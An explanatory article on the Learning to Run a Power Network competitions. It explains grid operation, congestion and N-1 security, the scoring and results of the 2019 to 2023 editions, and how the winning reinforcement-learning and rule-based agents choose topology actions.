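# What grid control competitions reveal about deploying learned agents in critical infrastructure

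## How a transmission grid is operated and what the competitions ask of an agent

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which programs try to keep a simulated high-voltage electricity grid running. The French grid operator, Réseau de Transport d'Électricité (RTE), started the series in 2019. Every five minutes of simulated time, each program, or agent, receives the state of the grid and chooses whether to change something. Some agents follow hand-written rules, but many of the best use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. However, the tool that the Dutch operator TenneT put into its control room to deal with overloaded lines relies on search and optimisation. Whether success in the competitions is good evidence for using learned agents on a real grid depends partly on how well the task matches the operator's job, so this section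 describes that job first.

### Limits, trips and cascades

A transmission system operator (TSO) is the organisation that runs a region's high-voltage grid and is responsible for its security. The grid consists of lines and cables that meet at substations. Power plants feed electricity into the grid at some substations, and transformers at others lower the voltage for the local networks that serve homes and factories. Staff in a control centre watch the whole grid day and night.

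*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions these operators must maintain at all times. No line or transformer may carry more than its thermal limit. Voltage must stay within about 90% to 110% of its nominal value. Generation must match consumption, and a mismatch shows up as a change in frequency. In Europe the frequency should be 50 Hz, and a deviation of about 2 Hz would probably bring down the entire grid. In the competitions, the simulation handles voltage and balance, leaving the agent to manage the thermal limits.

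Power lines have thermal limits because current heats metal. The heat grows with the square of the current, so a line at twice its limit produces four times as much heat as it would at the limit. Hot conductors expand, making the line sag, and if it sags far enough, electricity can jump to the ground or to objects below. Kelly and colleagues name this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Disconnecting the line is safer than letting it sag, so protection equipment does this automatically.

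When a line trips, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines, in proportions set by physics, and may push one of them over its limit. If that line trips too, the rest have still more to carry. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

Operators measure how close a line is to its thermal limit by its line loading, usually written ρ, which is the flow on the line divided by that limit. A line above 100% is overloaded. Congestion is a broader term that covers any line or transformer that exceeds its limit now or would exceed it after a fault.

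The second half of that definition matters because lines fail without warning, from lightning, wind or worn equipment. Engineers use N-0 to describe the grid when every element that should be in service is. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must also stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Operators therefore spend much of their effort preparing for faults that have not happened. In many places, the law requires them to meet this criterion.

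### What operators can do about an overloaded line

Power spreads over all available routes, and more of it flows along the routes that resist it less, so operators cannot send it from a chosen plant to a chosen town. They can only change the routes or how much power enters and leaves the grid at each point.

Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies by cost. The cheapest is switching a line in or out. Changing the connections inside a substation is about as cheap. Lines, generators and consumers connect there to thick metal conductors called busbars. While all the busbars are coupled, the substation acts as one electrical node. If the operator separates them and divides the equipment between them, the substation becomes two nodes, and power takes different paths through the surrounding grid. Line switching and busbar changes are called topology actions, and they cost almost nothing because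 the TSO owns the equipment.

The next option is redispatch, in which the TSO pays some power plants to produce more and others to produce less. The last resort is cutting off consumers. Later editions of the competitions also allow curtailment, which means ordering a wind or solar plant to produce less than the weather permits.

Operators already use topology actions, which cost little. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, cite the examples of RTE and Coreso, a coordination centre that serves several European TSOs. But they consider the option under-exploited. Kelly and colleagues do too, and explain that there are far too many possible configurations to simulate in the time available. Operators therefore rely on experience, which worked well while flows were predictable but works less well as wind and solar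 power grow.

Mathematical optimisation has not filled the gap either, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). Including every topology action makes the problem nonlinear, partly discrete and NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Most published methods avoid this by considering only line switching. Those that do split busbars tend to be slow, cover few substations, ignore voltage, or consider only a single moment in time.

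### A worked example with three lines

Working out where power will go takes a power flow calculation. Take a single line between substations A and B whose resistance is small enough to ignore. The power it carries is

$$P = \frac{V_A V_B \sin(\theta_A - \theta_B)}{x}$$

where $V$ is the voltage at each end, $\theta$ is the phase angle (how far along its cycle the alternating voltage is) and $x$ is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. An AC power flow solves the full nonlinear equations for the whole grid, voltages included. A DC power flow simplifies them. It holds every voltage at its nominal value and replaces the sine of the angle difference with the angle difference itself, leaving $P = (\theta_A - \theta_B)/x$ in suitable units. In spite of the name, the grid it describes still runs on alternating current. The competitions use AC, but Kelly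 and colleagues recommend DC as the way into the subject, and it is enough for a small example.

Suppose generators at substation A send 160 MW to substation B over three parallel lines. The lines have reactances of 1, 2 and 2 and limits of 75, 100 and 100 MW. They connect the same two nodes, so they share one angle difference, $\delta$, and carry $\delta$, $\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$. These flows must add up to 160, so $\delta$ is 80 and the lines carry 80, 40 and 40 MW. Line 1 is at 107% of its limit, while the other two are at 40%.

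Suppose the operator now splits the busbar at A, leaving a 70 MW generator connected to line 1 and a 90 MW generator connected to lines 2 and 3. Line 1 then carries only the 70 MW from its own generator, and lines 2 and 3 carry 45 MW each. This removes the overload without changing any power plant's output or costing the TSO anything.

What the split does to N-1 security is harder to judge. The same arithmetic, repeated with one line missing, gives this:

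| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | Line 1 at 107%, lines 2 and 3 at 40% | Line 1 at 93%, lines 2 and 3 at 45% |
| Line 1 lost | Lines 2 and 3 carry 80 MW each (80%) | The 70 MW generator is cut off |
| Line 2 or line 3 lost | Line 1 carries 107 MW (142%) | The surviving one of the pair carries 90 MW (90%) |

Losing line 1 was harmless before the split, but afterwards it strands a generator and leaves B 70 MW short. An action that cures an overload can therefore leave the grid vulnerable to an outage it could previously withstand, and this does not show in the line loadings just after the action. The split does remove a different danger, because the original arrangement was not N-1 secure either. Had line 2 failed, line 1 would have risen to 142% and tripped unless someone stepped in. Line 3 would then have carried 160 MW alone, at 160% of its limit,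 and would have tripped as well, leaving all three lines out of service.

Redispatch could have dealt with both. If line 2 or 3 fails, line 1 takes two thirds of the total, so the total must not exceed 112.5 MW. The TSO would have to pay generators at A to produce 47.5 MW less and generators on B's side to produce 47.5 MW more, for as long as the situation lasted. Congestion management often involves choosing between a free action that leaves some risk and an expensive one that leaves less.

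### Who runs the competitions, and why

RTE's motives, as Marot and colleagues described them in 2019, are largely financial and political. Weather-dependent generation makes flows less certain. Total consumption has stopped growing, so the revenue that would pay for new lines has stopped growing too, and the public often opposes building them. A TSO in that position has to run its existing grid closer to its limits. The team at RTE believed that topology actions could provide some of the flexibility this requires, and it wanted machine learning researchers to look for methods that power engineers had not found.

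The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions were modeled on Learning to Run, a 2017 contest in which participants trained a simulated human body to walk and run. The L2RPN website, *Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, compares the grid to a giant artificial body that also needs coordinated control. After the first L2RPN contest in 2019, RTE ran two rounds in 2020, one in 2021 on trust between agent and operator, and one in 2022 on a grid with very little fossil generation. In 2023, TU Delft repeated the 2022 task for students and researchers in the Netherlands, according to its announcement, *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* (2023).

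*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the larger 2020 contest, has many co-authors from outside RTE, including staff of Google Research, TenneT, University College London and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. The team wanted a shared benchmark that would do for grid operation what the ImageNet image collection did for computer vision. They had a fairly modest product in mind, a system that recommends actions to human operators.

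The competitions' lasting result may be Grid2Op, the open-source framework that has hosted every edition since 2020. It lets anyone build a simulated grid and test an agent on it. In May 2025 it joined LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's group of energy projects. Donnot (2025), in *Powering Up Open Innovation*, explains the move as a way to secure the framework's upkeep and attract contributors.

### The task as a Markov decision process

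In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Nobody would let a beginner learn this way on a live grid, which is why the simulator is indispensable. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state (or the odds of each possible next state) from the present state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action in a given state. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

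$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight than early ones.

In L2RPN, the state contains the output of every generator, the demand at every point, the flow on every line, the busbar each element is connected to, and counters that record how long a line has been overloaded or how long the agent must wait before changing equipment again. Strictly, according to the Grid2Op documentation, the state also includes all future demand and generation in the scenario. The agent observes the present in full but sees the future only through forecasts, where the environment supplies them.

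An agent can switch a line on or off, change the connections within a substation, redispatch generators, curtail renewables or, in later editions, charge and discharge batteries. It can also do nothing, which is often the right choice.

Each transition moves the grid forward five minutes. Grid2Op loads the next values of demand and generation and adjusts the generators for any redispatch or curtailment. It then applies the new topology and any line outages from maintenance or attack, and runs the power flow. After that, it simulates the protection equipment. If a line is too far over its limit, or has been over it for too long, Grid2Op disconnects the line and runs the power flow again, repeating this until no more lines trip. A cascade can therefore happen within one five-minute step. If the power flow has no solution, the scenario ends.

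Participants may use any reward for training, but the organisers rank the agents by a separate measure, which in the 2020 contest was a monetary cost. Under the official rules, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), this cost includes energy lost as heat in the lines, at the market price, and redispatched energy, at twice the market price. After a blackout, it also includes all the demand that goes unserved until the end of the scenario, at a rate above the market price. Demand is so much larger than losses or redispatch that the cost of an early blackout outweighs all the other costs.

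Marot and colleagues explained in 2019 why grid operation is treated as a sequence of decisions rather than a separate choice of the best configuration at each moment. The agent's actions do not affect demand or weather, so if it could rearrange the grid freely at every step and there were no risk of cascading failures, each step would be a separate problem and simpler methods would do well. Limits on action connect the steps, because an agent that uses a substation now cannot use it again for a while and may need it during that time. This also makes learning harder, since a blackout may result from a poor choice made the day before, and the reward does not identify which choice it was.

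### The rules of the game

A scenario in the 2020 contest lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. It ended early, in a "game over", if some consumers lost supply, if the grid broke into separate islands, or if more power plants dropped out than the rules allowed. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a stricter condition, under which the game ends if any load or generator is isolated. On that reading, the game on the three-line grid would end as soon as line 1 failed after the split.

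Under the 2020 rules, a line disconnected at once if it carried more than 200% of its limit. A smaller overload could last two steps, or ten minutes, before the line tripped. (The list of settings further down the rules page gives three steps.) A line that tripped this way then stayed out for twelve steps, or an hour of simulated time.

Agents could also change the status of only one line and the layout of only one substation per step. The changed line or substation then had a cooldown of three steps. The worked examples in Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game* show that after a change, the next three attempts on the same equipment are illegal and the fourth succeeds, so an agent can alter a given substation at most once every twenty minutes. Grid2Op replaces an illegal action with doing nothing, which can be a heavy penalty during an overload.

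These limits are based on those of human operators. According to an introductory notebook for Grid2Op, they exist because a real operator would never switch off half the lines of a grid, and people cannot attend to many substations at once.

### Why there are so many actions

Even with those limits, the number of possible actions at each step is enormous, mainly because of the substations. Each element in a substation can connect to either of two busbars, so a substation with $N$ elements has up to $2^N$ arrangements, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Half of these are duplicates, since exchanging the two busbars changes nothing electrically. Six elements give 32 distinct arrangements, but 17 elements give 65,536, so a single large substation can account for most of the actions on a grid.

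Combining substations produces far more possible configurations. The grid in the 2019 contest had 14 substations, 20 lines, and 16 generators and loads. Marot and colleagues put its possible busbar configurations at $2^{56}$, or about 70 million billion, and its line-switching combinations at another $2^{20}$, about a million. Because the agent may change only one substation per step, its number of substation choices is the sum of the arrangements at each substation rather than their product. On the 118-substation grid of the 2020 contest, the agent still had more than 70,000 discrete actions, plus 40 continuous quantities for adjusting generation.

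A computer with enough time can check 70,000 options for a single step, but three steps in a row allow more than 300 trillion sequences. Marot and colleagues' 2021 retrospective gives a limit of 30 minutes of computing for 24 week-long scenarios. An agent that survived them all would have about 37 milliseconds per step, including the time needed to run the simulation. Agents therefore could not try every action and needed some way to choose a few to examine more closely.

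### Trying an action before taking it

Grid2Op's "simulate" function lets an agent test a candidate action without advancing the real simulation. It returns a prediction of the grid after that action, with the line loadings, the reward and whether the game would be over. Usually, a neural network or a set of rules proposes a short list of actions, and the agent simulates each one and carries out the one with the best result. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* illustrates this pattern with sample code. An agent can also chain the calls to look several steps ahead, if forecasts reach that far.

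The function relies on forecasts, which in 2019 had a random error of 5%, and it does not predict faults. Each call takes computing time. Organisers can also cap the number of calls per step or per scenario, although Grid2Op's *Parameters* set no cap by default.

An agent can use the same tools to check security by simulating an action together with the loss of a line. In the three-line grid, simulating the split alone would show line 1 falling from 107% to 93% and no problems. Only a second simulation, with line 1 out of service, would show that the generator is stranded. The rules do not require this second simulation, so Van der Sar and colleagues class the basic game as an N-0 setting, in contrast to the N-1 standard that TSOs follow.

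The organisers responded by adding an opponent, a part of the environment that disconnects lines during the scenario. The one they introduced in the larger 2020 contest disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. After the split, line 1 is by far the most heavily loaded of the three, so this opponent would have a good chance of exposing the mistake. A generator that depended on one lightly loaded line would be just as insecure by the N-1 criterion, but the opponent would probably not disconnect that line, and the agent's mistake would go undetected.

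## What the competitions from 2019 to 2023 measured and found

RTE and its partners held seven contests between 2019 and 2023. The grid grew from 14 substations to 118, and most contests added a difficulty the previous one lacked. The scoring rules and test scenarios also changed, so a higher score in a later year does not mean a better agent.

| Edition | Substations | What was new | Top of the ranking |
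|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | First contest, topology actions only | Geirina, all ten test scenarios finished |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Larger grid, planned maintenance | KAIST |
| Late 2020, robustness track | 36 | Opponent, redispatch | Baidu, 59.26 |
| Late 2020, adaptability track | 118 | Unknown share of renewables, redispatch | Baidu, 51.06 |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Xd_silly, 16 of 24 scenarios finished |
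| 2022 | 118 | Under 3% fossil generation, batteries, curtailment | Maze-RL |
| Delft, 2023 | 118 | Nothing (the 2022 task again) | BYZ-UCSC, 58.98 |
| Paris region, 2023 | 118 | Three zones, alerts, a carbon objective | Artelys, 64.96 |

### 2019: ten short scenarios on a small grid

The first contest ran for six weeks from May 2019. A hundred participants signed up, and 15 were particularly active. To make sure that solutions existed, Marot and colleagues picked a small standard test grid and left out faults and maintenance. Overloads came only from peaks in demand or production.

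The organisers decided how much congestion the agents would face, because the standard grid comes without thermal limits and they had to set their own. They chose limits that produced overloads about 3% of the time if nobody acted, and checked that a few fixed topologies could clear 85% of these overloads.

At each step, the score added up $1 - \rho^2$ over all the lines, where ρ is the line loading and an overloaded line counts as zero. Reducing the load on a heavily loaded line therefore raised the score more than the same reduction on a lightly loaded one. On the three-line grid of the previous section, splitting the busbar would have raised the score from 1.68 to 1.72, a small gain for removing an overload. The main incentive was to avoid a game over, which at any point reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero.

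The ten hidden test scenarios lasted from one to three days. According to L2RPN's slides, the organisers chose two that the do-nothing agent could finish, six that it failed but their own baseline agents could solve, and two that the baselines also failed. Three entries finished all ten, two of them from the winning team, Geirina. All three used machine learning, including reinforcement learning.

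That perfect record did not hold when Marot and colleagues ran the agents on a larger batch of month-long scenarios. Geirina's agent failed five, the runner-up's failed eleven, and an expert system that had failed one of the ten test scenarios failed nine. There was one scenario that every agent failed.

They also built an "oracle" that was given each scenario's future and searched thousands of topologies for the best sequence. On a scale where the do-nothing agent scores 0 and the oracle scores 100, Geirina's agent scored between 47 and 93 on the ten test scenarios, with a mean of about 72. It kept the grid running but left a good deal of spare capacity unused.

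### 2020: a bigger grid, then an opponent

The spring 2020 contest moved to a 36-substation section of the standard 118-substation grid. It added planned maintenance and gave agents about 65,000 topology actions to choose from. L2RPN's *Competitions*, the organisers' page on the series, lists more than 50 active participants. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won.

The larger contest then ran from July to October and was attached to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It attracted over 300 participants and more than 2,700 submissions, about ten times as many submissions as in 2019. Of the teams that entered, 64 reached the leaderboard. Both of the contest's tracks allowed redispatch. The robustness track kept the 36-substation grid and added the opponent. The adaptability track used all 118 substations and varied the energy mix. Participants trained their agents on mixes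 with 10% to 30% renewables, and the organisers tested the agents on mixes not used in training.

Marot and colleagues report agents' scores with and without the opponent, which show how much difficulty it added. The spring runner-up, which had never trained against an opponent, scored 58.21 without one and 19.10 with one. The top three agents of the later contest had trained against it, and their scores fell much less, but their order changed. The third-placed agent was the best of the three without the opponent, at 73.73, and the worst with it, at 45.00. Agents' ranking on one version of the task can therefore be a poor predictor of their ranking on another, even on the same grid.

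### How the late 2020 score works

The organisers converted each week's operating cost into a score with four fixed points:

- **−100**: an immediate blackout
- **0**: the cost run up by the do-nothing agent
- **80**: a completed week
- **100**: a completed week with operating costs cut by a further 20%

The cost of a blackout is so large that, with steady demand and a scale that is linear between the fixed points, the score depends almost entirely on survival time. Suppose the do-nothing agent blacks out after one day of a seven-day scenario. An agent that lasts four days has survived three of the remaining six days, so it scores about 40. One that lasts only half a day scores about −50. An agent therefore loses more points by failing twelve hours before the do-nothing agent than it gains by outlasting it by three days.

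The effect is worse when the do-nothing agent fails early. If that agent survives ten steps, an agent that survives eight loses 20 points for failing two steps, or ten minutes, sooner. Marot and colleagues concede that the scale was "a bit too harsh" in such cases, where agents lost up to 20 points over a few steps.

Leaderboard scores are averages over 24 test weeks, two from each month. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won the robustness track with 59.26 to Huawei's 46.89. Baidu also won the adaptability track, but by a much smaller margin, scoring 51.06 to 49.32 for Huawei's rule-based agent. Four of the top five agents on each track used reinforcement learning. No agent earned any of the 20 points for lower costs, so the maximum score in practice was 80.

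An average like this does not determine the number of blackouts. A score of 50 could mean that an agent completed 15 weeks and failed in the other nine exactly when the do-nothing agent did. It could also mean 24 blackouts, each five eighths of the way from the do-nothing agent's failure to the end of the week. Baidu's robustness agent completed at most 15 weeks, because no agent finished the other nine. Completing 15 would give an average of 50, so at least nine points of its score came from weeks in which it outlasted the do-nothing agent and then failed.

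Small gaps between teams deserve little weight. In the table that compares scores with and without the opponent, Huawei's robustness agent scored 52.42 with the opponent, 5.5 points above its official result. That difference is larger than the 1.74 points between first and second place on the adaptability track.

Teams could also overfit their agents to the particular weeks in the validation set, because during the feedback phase they could submit agents repeatedly and see how long each survived in every scenario. The organisers therefore ranked the teams on a second hidden set. One team, UN-aiGridOperator, scored ten points lower on this set than on the validation set, while the other leading teams kept their order and roughly their scores. These results are reassuring about the ranking, but because both sets came from the same statistical distribution, they don't show how the agents would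 perform on a grid whose weather, demand or faults follow a different pattern.

### The weeks that nobody finished

Marot and colleagues write that almost all of the nine unfinished robustness weeks fell in winter, when demand is higher and the lines are more heavily loaded. This is true if winter is counted as November to March, when seven of the nine occurred. The other two were in October and April.

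They also judged afterwards whether an agent could have kept the grid running through each week. Four weeks looked feasible with topology actions alone, and three would have needed redispatch as well. The last two looked nearly impossible without tools the contest did not offer, such as voltage control or disconnecting some consumers. If these judgements are right, better agents could have prevented most of the nine failures, but nobody has proved that a solution existed for any of them.

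On the adaptability track, weeks with a higher share of renewables were harder. The test used four energy mixes, with 17%, 22%, 27% and 32% renewables. The seven weeks that no agent finished all came from the two mixes with the most renewables.

High-renewable weeks on this grid were harder, but the results do not separate the effects of poor generalisation from those of limited grid capacity. Agents may have coped badly with conditions outside their training, since 32% was slightly beyond the training range, but they also failed at 27%, which was well inside it. Some of the difficulty was physical. In several weeks with the highest mix, one substation had more renewable power than the surrounding lines could carry away. Three of the seven weeks also began with so many overloads that the organisers thought no agent could have saved them.

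### The "super-human" claim

In the abstract of the published paper on the results, Marot and colleagues promise "one super-human performance demonstration". The demonstration covers a few hours of one December week on the robustness track. At six in the morning, the opponent disconnected a very high voltage line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the grid. The power moved onto smaller lines and overloaded some of them, while demand kept rising until ten. Only Baidu's agent survived, taking 20 actions in about four hours, some in combined sequences of three to five.

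No operator was scored on that week or on any other. The argument for "super-human" is that the agent used combinations of more than three actions, which people find hard to study. That argument concerns only the form of the solution. Without a trial, there is no way to tell whether an operator would have saved the grid with fewer or different actions, or failed. A fair trial would give experienced operators the same weeks, permitted actions and scoring rule, along with a simulator for trying out actions.

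The label is even odder because the agent soon failed under another attack, one that Marot and colleagues believe a human "could most probably have solved". Yet they also list that week as one of two that looked nearly impossible without additional tools. Both statements can be true only if the human they imagine has tools that the agent lacked. Their conclusion is more modest than their abstract. They regard the agent as an assistant to an operator and do not recommend putting it in charge.

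The episode still shows that topology changes and redispatch could keep the grid running through that attack, though none of the other agents found a way to do it. This is useful because an operator who saw such a sequence could check it in a simulator, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

### 2021 and 2022: trust, then a grid without fossil fuels

The 2021 contest returned to the 36-substation grid, with maintenance and line attacks, and also scored agents on whether they raised an alarm before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 test scenarios. In late 2020, no agent had completed more than 15 of 24 weeks on the same grid. This difference doesn't show progress, because the 2021 agents faced different scenarios, and one more or one fewer difficult week would account for it.

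The 2022 competition modelled a grid for 2050. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the 118-substation grid with 186 lines and 62 generators, on which fossil fuels supply less than 3% of the electricity. Van der Sar and colleagues put the share of wind and solar at 40%. Because so few plants could raise or lower their output on request, the organisers added seven batteries and allowed curtailment to give agents other ways to adjust the balance of power across the grid. Participants received 32 years of simulated operation for training. The score used the same range and kinds of cost as in 2020, plus a cost for using the batteries.

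The contest probably could not test whether RTE's carbon-neutral scenarios are viable, although Serré and colleagues present it as such a test. A blackout may be the agent's fault rather than a flaw in the scenario, and a completed week shows only that this synthetic grid, with this set of plants and batteries, could run for that week without a blackout. The program that generated the scenarios had also favoured renewable plants and curtailed their surplus where necessary, which solved part of the balancing problem before any agent received them.

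L2RPN Baselines' *External Contributions*, a list of published agents, records the winner as Maze-RL, a team that had come third in 2021. Its agent used reinforcement learning, while the second- and third-place agents used no learning in their final form.

### The two contests of 2023

TU Delft's contest reused the 2022 environment, so its results also give an idea of what agents could score on the carbon-neutral grid. TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), the slides from the closing session, lists 90 registrations, 12 teams and 410 submissions. The winning team, BYZ-UCSC, scored 58.98, the second team had scores of 54.44 and 52.01, and the third had 42.44. CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) states that each team's last successful submission was run once on a private dataset. This prevented teams from tuning to the final test, but the scores also include any luck in that single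 run.

The Paris region and RTE ran the other contest. The region offered up to €500,000 towards a development project between the winner and RTE, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"*. The 118-substation grid now had an energy mix meant to resemble France's in 2035, with 30% renewables. It also had three zones, and an agent could act in all three at the same step.

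The French consultancy Artelys came first on the final leaderboard. Its white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), breaks down the top three entrants' scores into three parts: operating cost, avoidance of renewable curtailment, and an "assistant" score for warning of line outages that the agent could not handle.

| | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
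| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The totals match weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for the assistant score. The second entrant did slightly better than Artelys's agent on operation and much better on renewables, so the ranking depends on how much weight the organisers gave to warnings. If the assistant score is left out and the other two keep their relative weights, the second entrant leads by 69.2 to 66.2. A TSO that wanted an agent to keep the grid running cheaply would have had reason to prefer the second entrant, while one that wanted an assistant that warns operators when it may fail would have chosen Artelys's.

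Accounts of the results conflict. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a single 2023 contest, a repeat of 2022, and rank Artelys second behind an entry they call LJN-2024. They seem to have merged the two events, but that does not explain why their ranking differs from Artelys's leaderboard.

*Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, a blog post by danglive, reports that an agent developed further after the contest scored 61.33 on the Paris region dataset and completed 150 of 208 weeks. Although its score was only a few points below the top of the leaderboard, the agent failed in more than a quarter of the weeks.

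### What came after

The series appears to have stopped there. RTE has since taken part in contests on related problems that do not involve an agent running a grid. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes one on faster power flow calculation. The programme of LF Energy's September 2026 summit (LF Energy, 2026) included another, the 7K Challenge, in which participants reconstruct a plausible operating state for a 7,000-node model of the French grid.

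The nearest thing to a successor comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for network operation. Its *AI Competitions* announced plans for three contests in 2026, including one on power grids with Grid2Op. One of the others, on railways, opened in May (Egli, 2026, *Flatland-rl*), but it is unclear whether the power grid contest went ahead. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) is a new benchmark for the same kind of task. It divides control of the grid among several agents, an approach that earlier work had mostly neglected.

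### Why a leaderboard does not give a failure rate

Within one contest, every agent faces the same scenarios under the same rules, so a large gap between two scores is good evidence that one agent was better at that task. A completed week also shows that a workable series of actions existed. Neither result shows how often an agent would fail on a TSO's own grid.

The 2021 result makes the temptation clear. The best agents failed in 8 of 24 scenarios, which looks like a blackout one week in three. But the rate over a year depends on how often each kind of week occurs:

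$$P(\text{blackout}) = \sum_k P(k)\, P(\text{blackout} \mid k)$$

where $k$ stands for a kind of week. A contest gives a rough estimate of the second factor, the chance of failure in each kind of week. The organisers set the first factor themselves when they choose the test. In 2019 they fixed the number of easy, medium and hard scenarios in advance. In late 2020 they picked weeks to cover the range of problems that operators face, and then let an opponent disconnect heavily loaded lines.

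A test with many hard weeks can overstate how often an agent would fail in operation. A hypothetical agent that fails in half of all hard weeks and never in an ordinary one would fail in 8 of 24 test weeks if 16 of them were hard. On a grid with one hard week a year, the same agent would cause a blackout about once every two years. A test can also understate failures by leaving out a kind of trouble that is common in reality. The 2019 contest had no line faults, so it could not have revealed an agent that handled them badly.

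Even a random sample of 24 real weeks would be too small to show how reliable an agent is. Completing 16 of them would be consistent with a true completion rate from about 47% to 82%, at the 95% confidence level. Completing all 24 would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 12% a week, or six blackouts a year. Testing for the reliability a TSO needs would take thousands of weeks, chosen to match the conditions on its own grid.

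A game over can also represent something much smaller than a widespread blackout. In late 2020, losing the consumers at a single substation was enough to end a scenario. On a real grid, that could be a local outage that staff repair within hours while everyone else keeps power. One town losing power and the whole grid collapsing are therefore scored the same way.

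## How the winning agents choose an action

Most of the successful agents choose actions in much the same way, whichever learning algorithm their teams used. They follow hand-written rules when no line is near its limit. They use a learned policy only when a line nears its limit, and even then usually just to generate candidate actions to simulate.

### The common pipeline

Details differ from team to team, but the shared procedure looks roughly like this:

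```
at each five-minute step:
    if a disconnected line may be reconnected:
        reconnect it
    else if the highest line loading is below the threshold:
        if the layout has changed and undoing a change looks safe:
            undo it at one substation
        else:
            do nothing
    else:
        shortlist = the K actions the policy ranks highest
        simulate each action on the shortlist
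        discard any that break a rule or end the game
        take the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading
```

Teams added these parts over several contests. According to van der Sar and colleagues, one of the top agents of 2019 introduced the loading threshold and simulated its highest-ranked actions. The spring 2020 winner added the reconnection rule, and Baidu's agent added the return to the original layout later that year.

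The agents wait to act until a line's loading reaches a threshold, which ranges from 60% to 100% of the line's limit and averages about 93%. Some agents compare the threshold with the present loading, others with the loading they predict for the next step if they do nothing. Waiting speeds up training because the policy doesn't have to learn when to leave a healthy grid alone. It also gives the agent fewer chances to do damage. This second advantage is important because only 7 of the 50 teams in the spring 2020 contest scored better than an agent that never acts, according to *1st Place at L2RPN Challenge 2020 WCCI*, an account by a member of the winning team.

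The other two rules come from engineering experience. A grid with more lines in service can usually absorb a shock better, so agents reconnect lines as soon as the cooldown allows. Many teams also assume that the grid is most resilient when every substation works as a single node, so their agents undo splits once line loadings fall below a threshold, typically between 80% and 95%. The 2022 winner waits a minimum time between these reversals to avoid switching back and forth between two layouts.

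RTE designed its example agent for the 2022 contest similarly. The agent tries reconnecting lines or doing nothing before it uses its neural network, because, as Serré and colleagues explain, simple rules are enough in most situations.

### Shortening the list of actions

A policy that must rank tens of thousands of actions is hard to train, so almost every team first cut the list. Some cuts are free. For a substation with $n$ elements, of which $m$ are generators, loads or batteries, van der Sar and colleagues count the usable arrangements as

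$$2^{n-1} - (2^m - 1)$$

The first term counts the distinct ways to divide the elements between two busbars. The second subtracts those that put elements on a busbar with no line, which would cut them off from the grid. In the three-line example, substation A has two generators and three lines, so 13 of its 16 arrangements are usable.

A stricter rule requires at least two lines on every busbar in use, so that losing one line cannot isolate the busbar. At substation A, this rule would forbid every split, including the one that relieved the overload but left a generator connected by a single line. But it excludes few actions on the larger 36-substation grid, where 65,985 of the 66,810 usable busbar actions pass.

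Teams therefore built the list by brute force. They ran a simple agent through many scenarios, had it simulate every available action whenever the grid was in trouble, and kept the actions it picked most often. Marot and colleagues report that the leading teams of late 2020 all ended up with 1,000 or fewer discrete actions.

Van der Sar and colleagues point out that this method selects actions that help immediately, so it can drop an action that helps only in combination with another. The list is also specific to the grid and scenarios used to build it. After a new line or substation comes into service, the list may no longer contain the best remedies, and the policy cannot propose anything that isn't on it.

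The four designs below differ most in how they handle this list and in how they train the policy.

| | KAIST, spring 2020 | Baidu, late 2020 | Huawei, late 2020 | enliteAI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busbar actions kept | 66,674 | 732 or 1,000, depending on the grid | 208 | 2,000 |
| Loading that triggers the policy | 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 98% |
| Training method | Soft actor-critic | Evolution strategies | Imitation, then proximal policy optimisation | AlphaZero-style tree search |
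| Returns to original layout | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### KAIST: aiming for a layout

KAIST's team kept nearly all the actions, leaving out only those at small substations, and made the problem manageable by changing what the neural network has to produce. *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (Yoon et al., 2021) calls the method a semi-Markov afterstate actor-critic.

An actor-critic method trains two networks together. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which is used to judge whether the choice was better or worse than expected. KAIST used a variant called soft actor-critic, which adds a small bonus to the reward for randomness in the actor's choices, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives during training.

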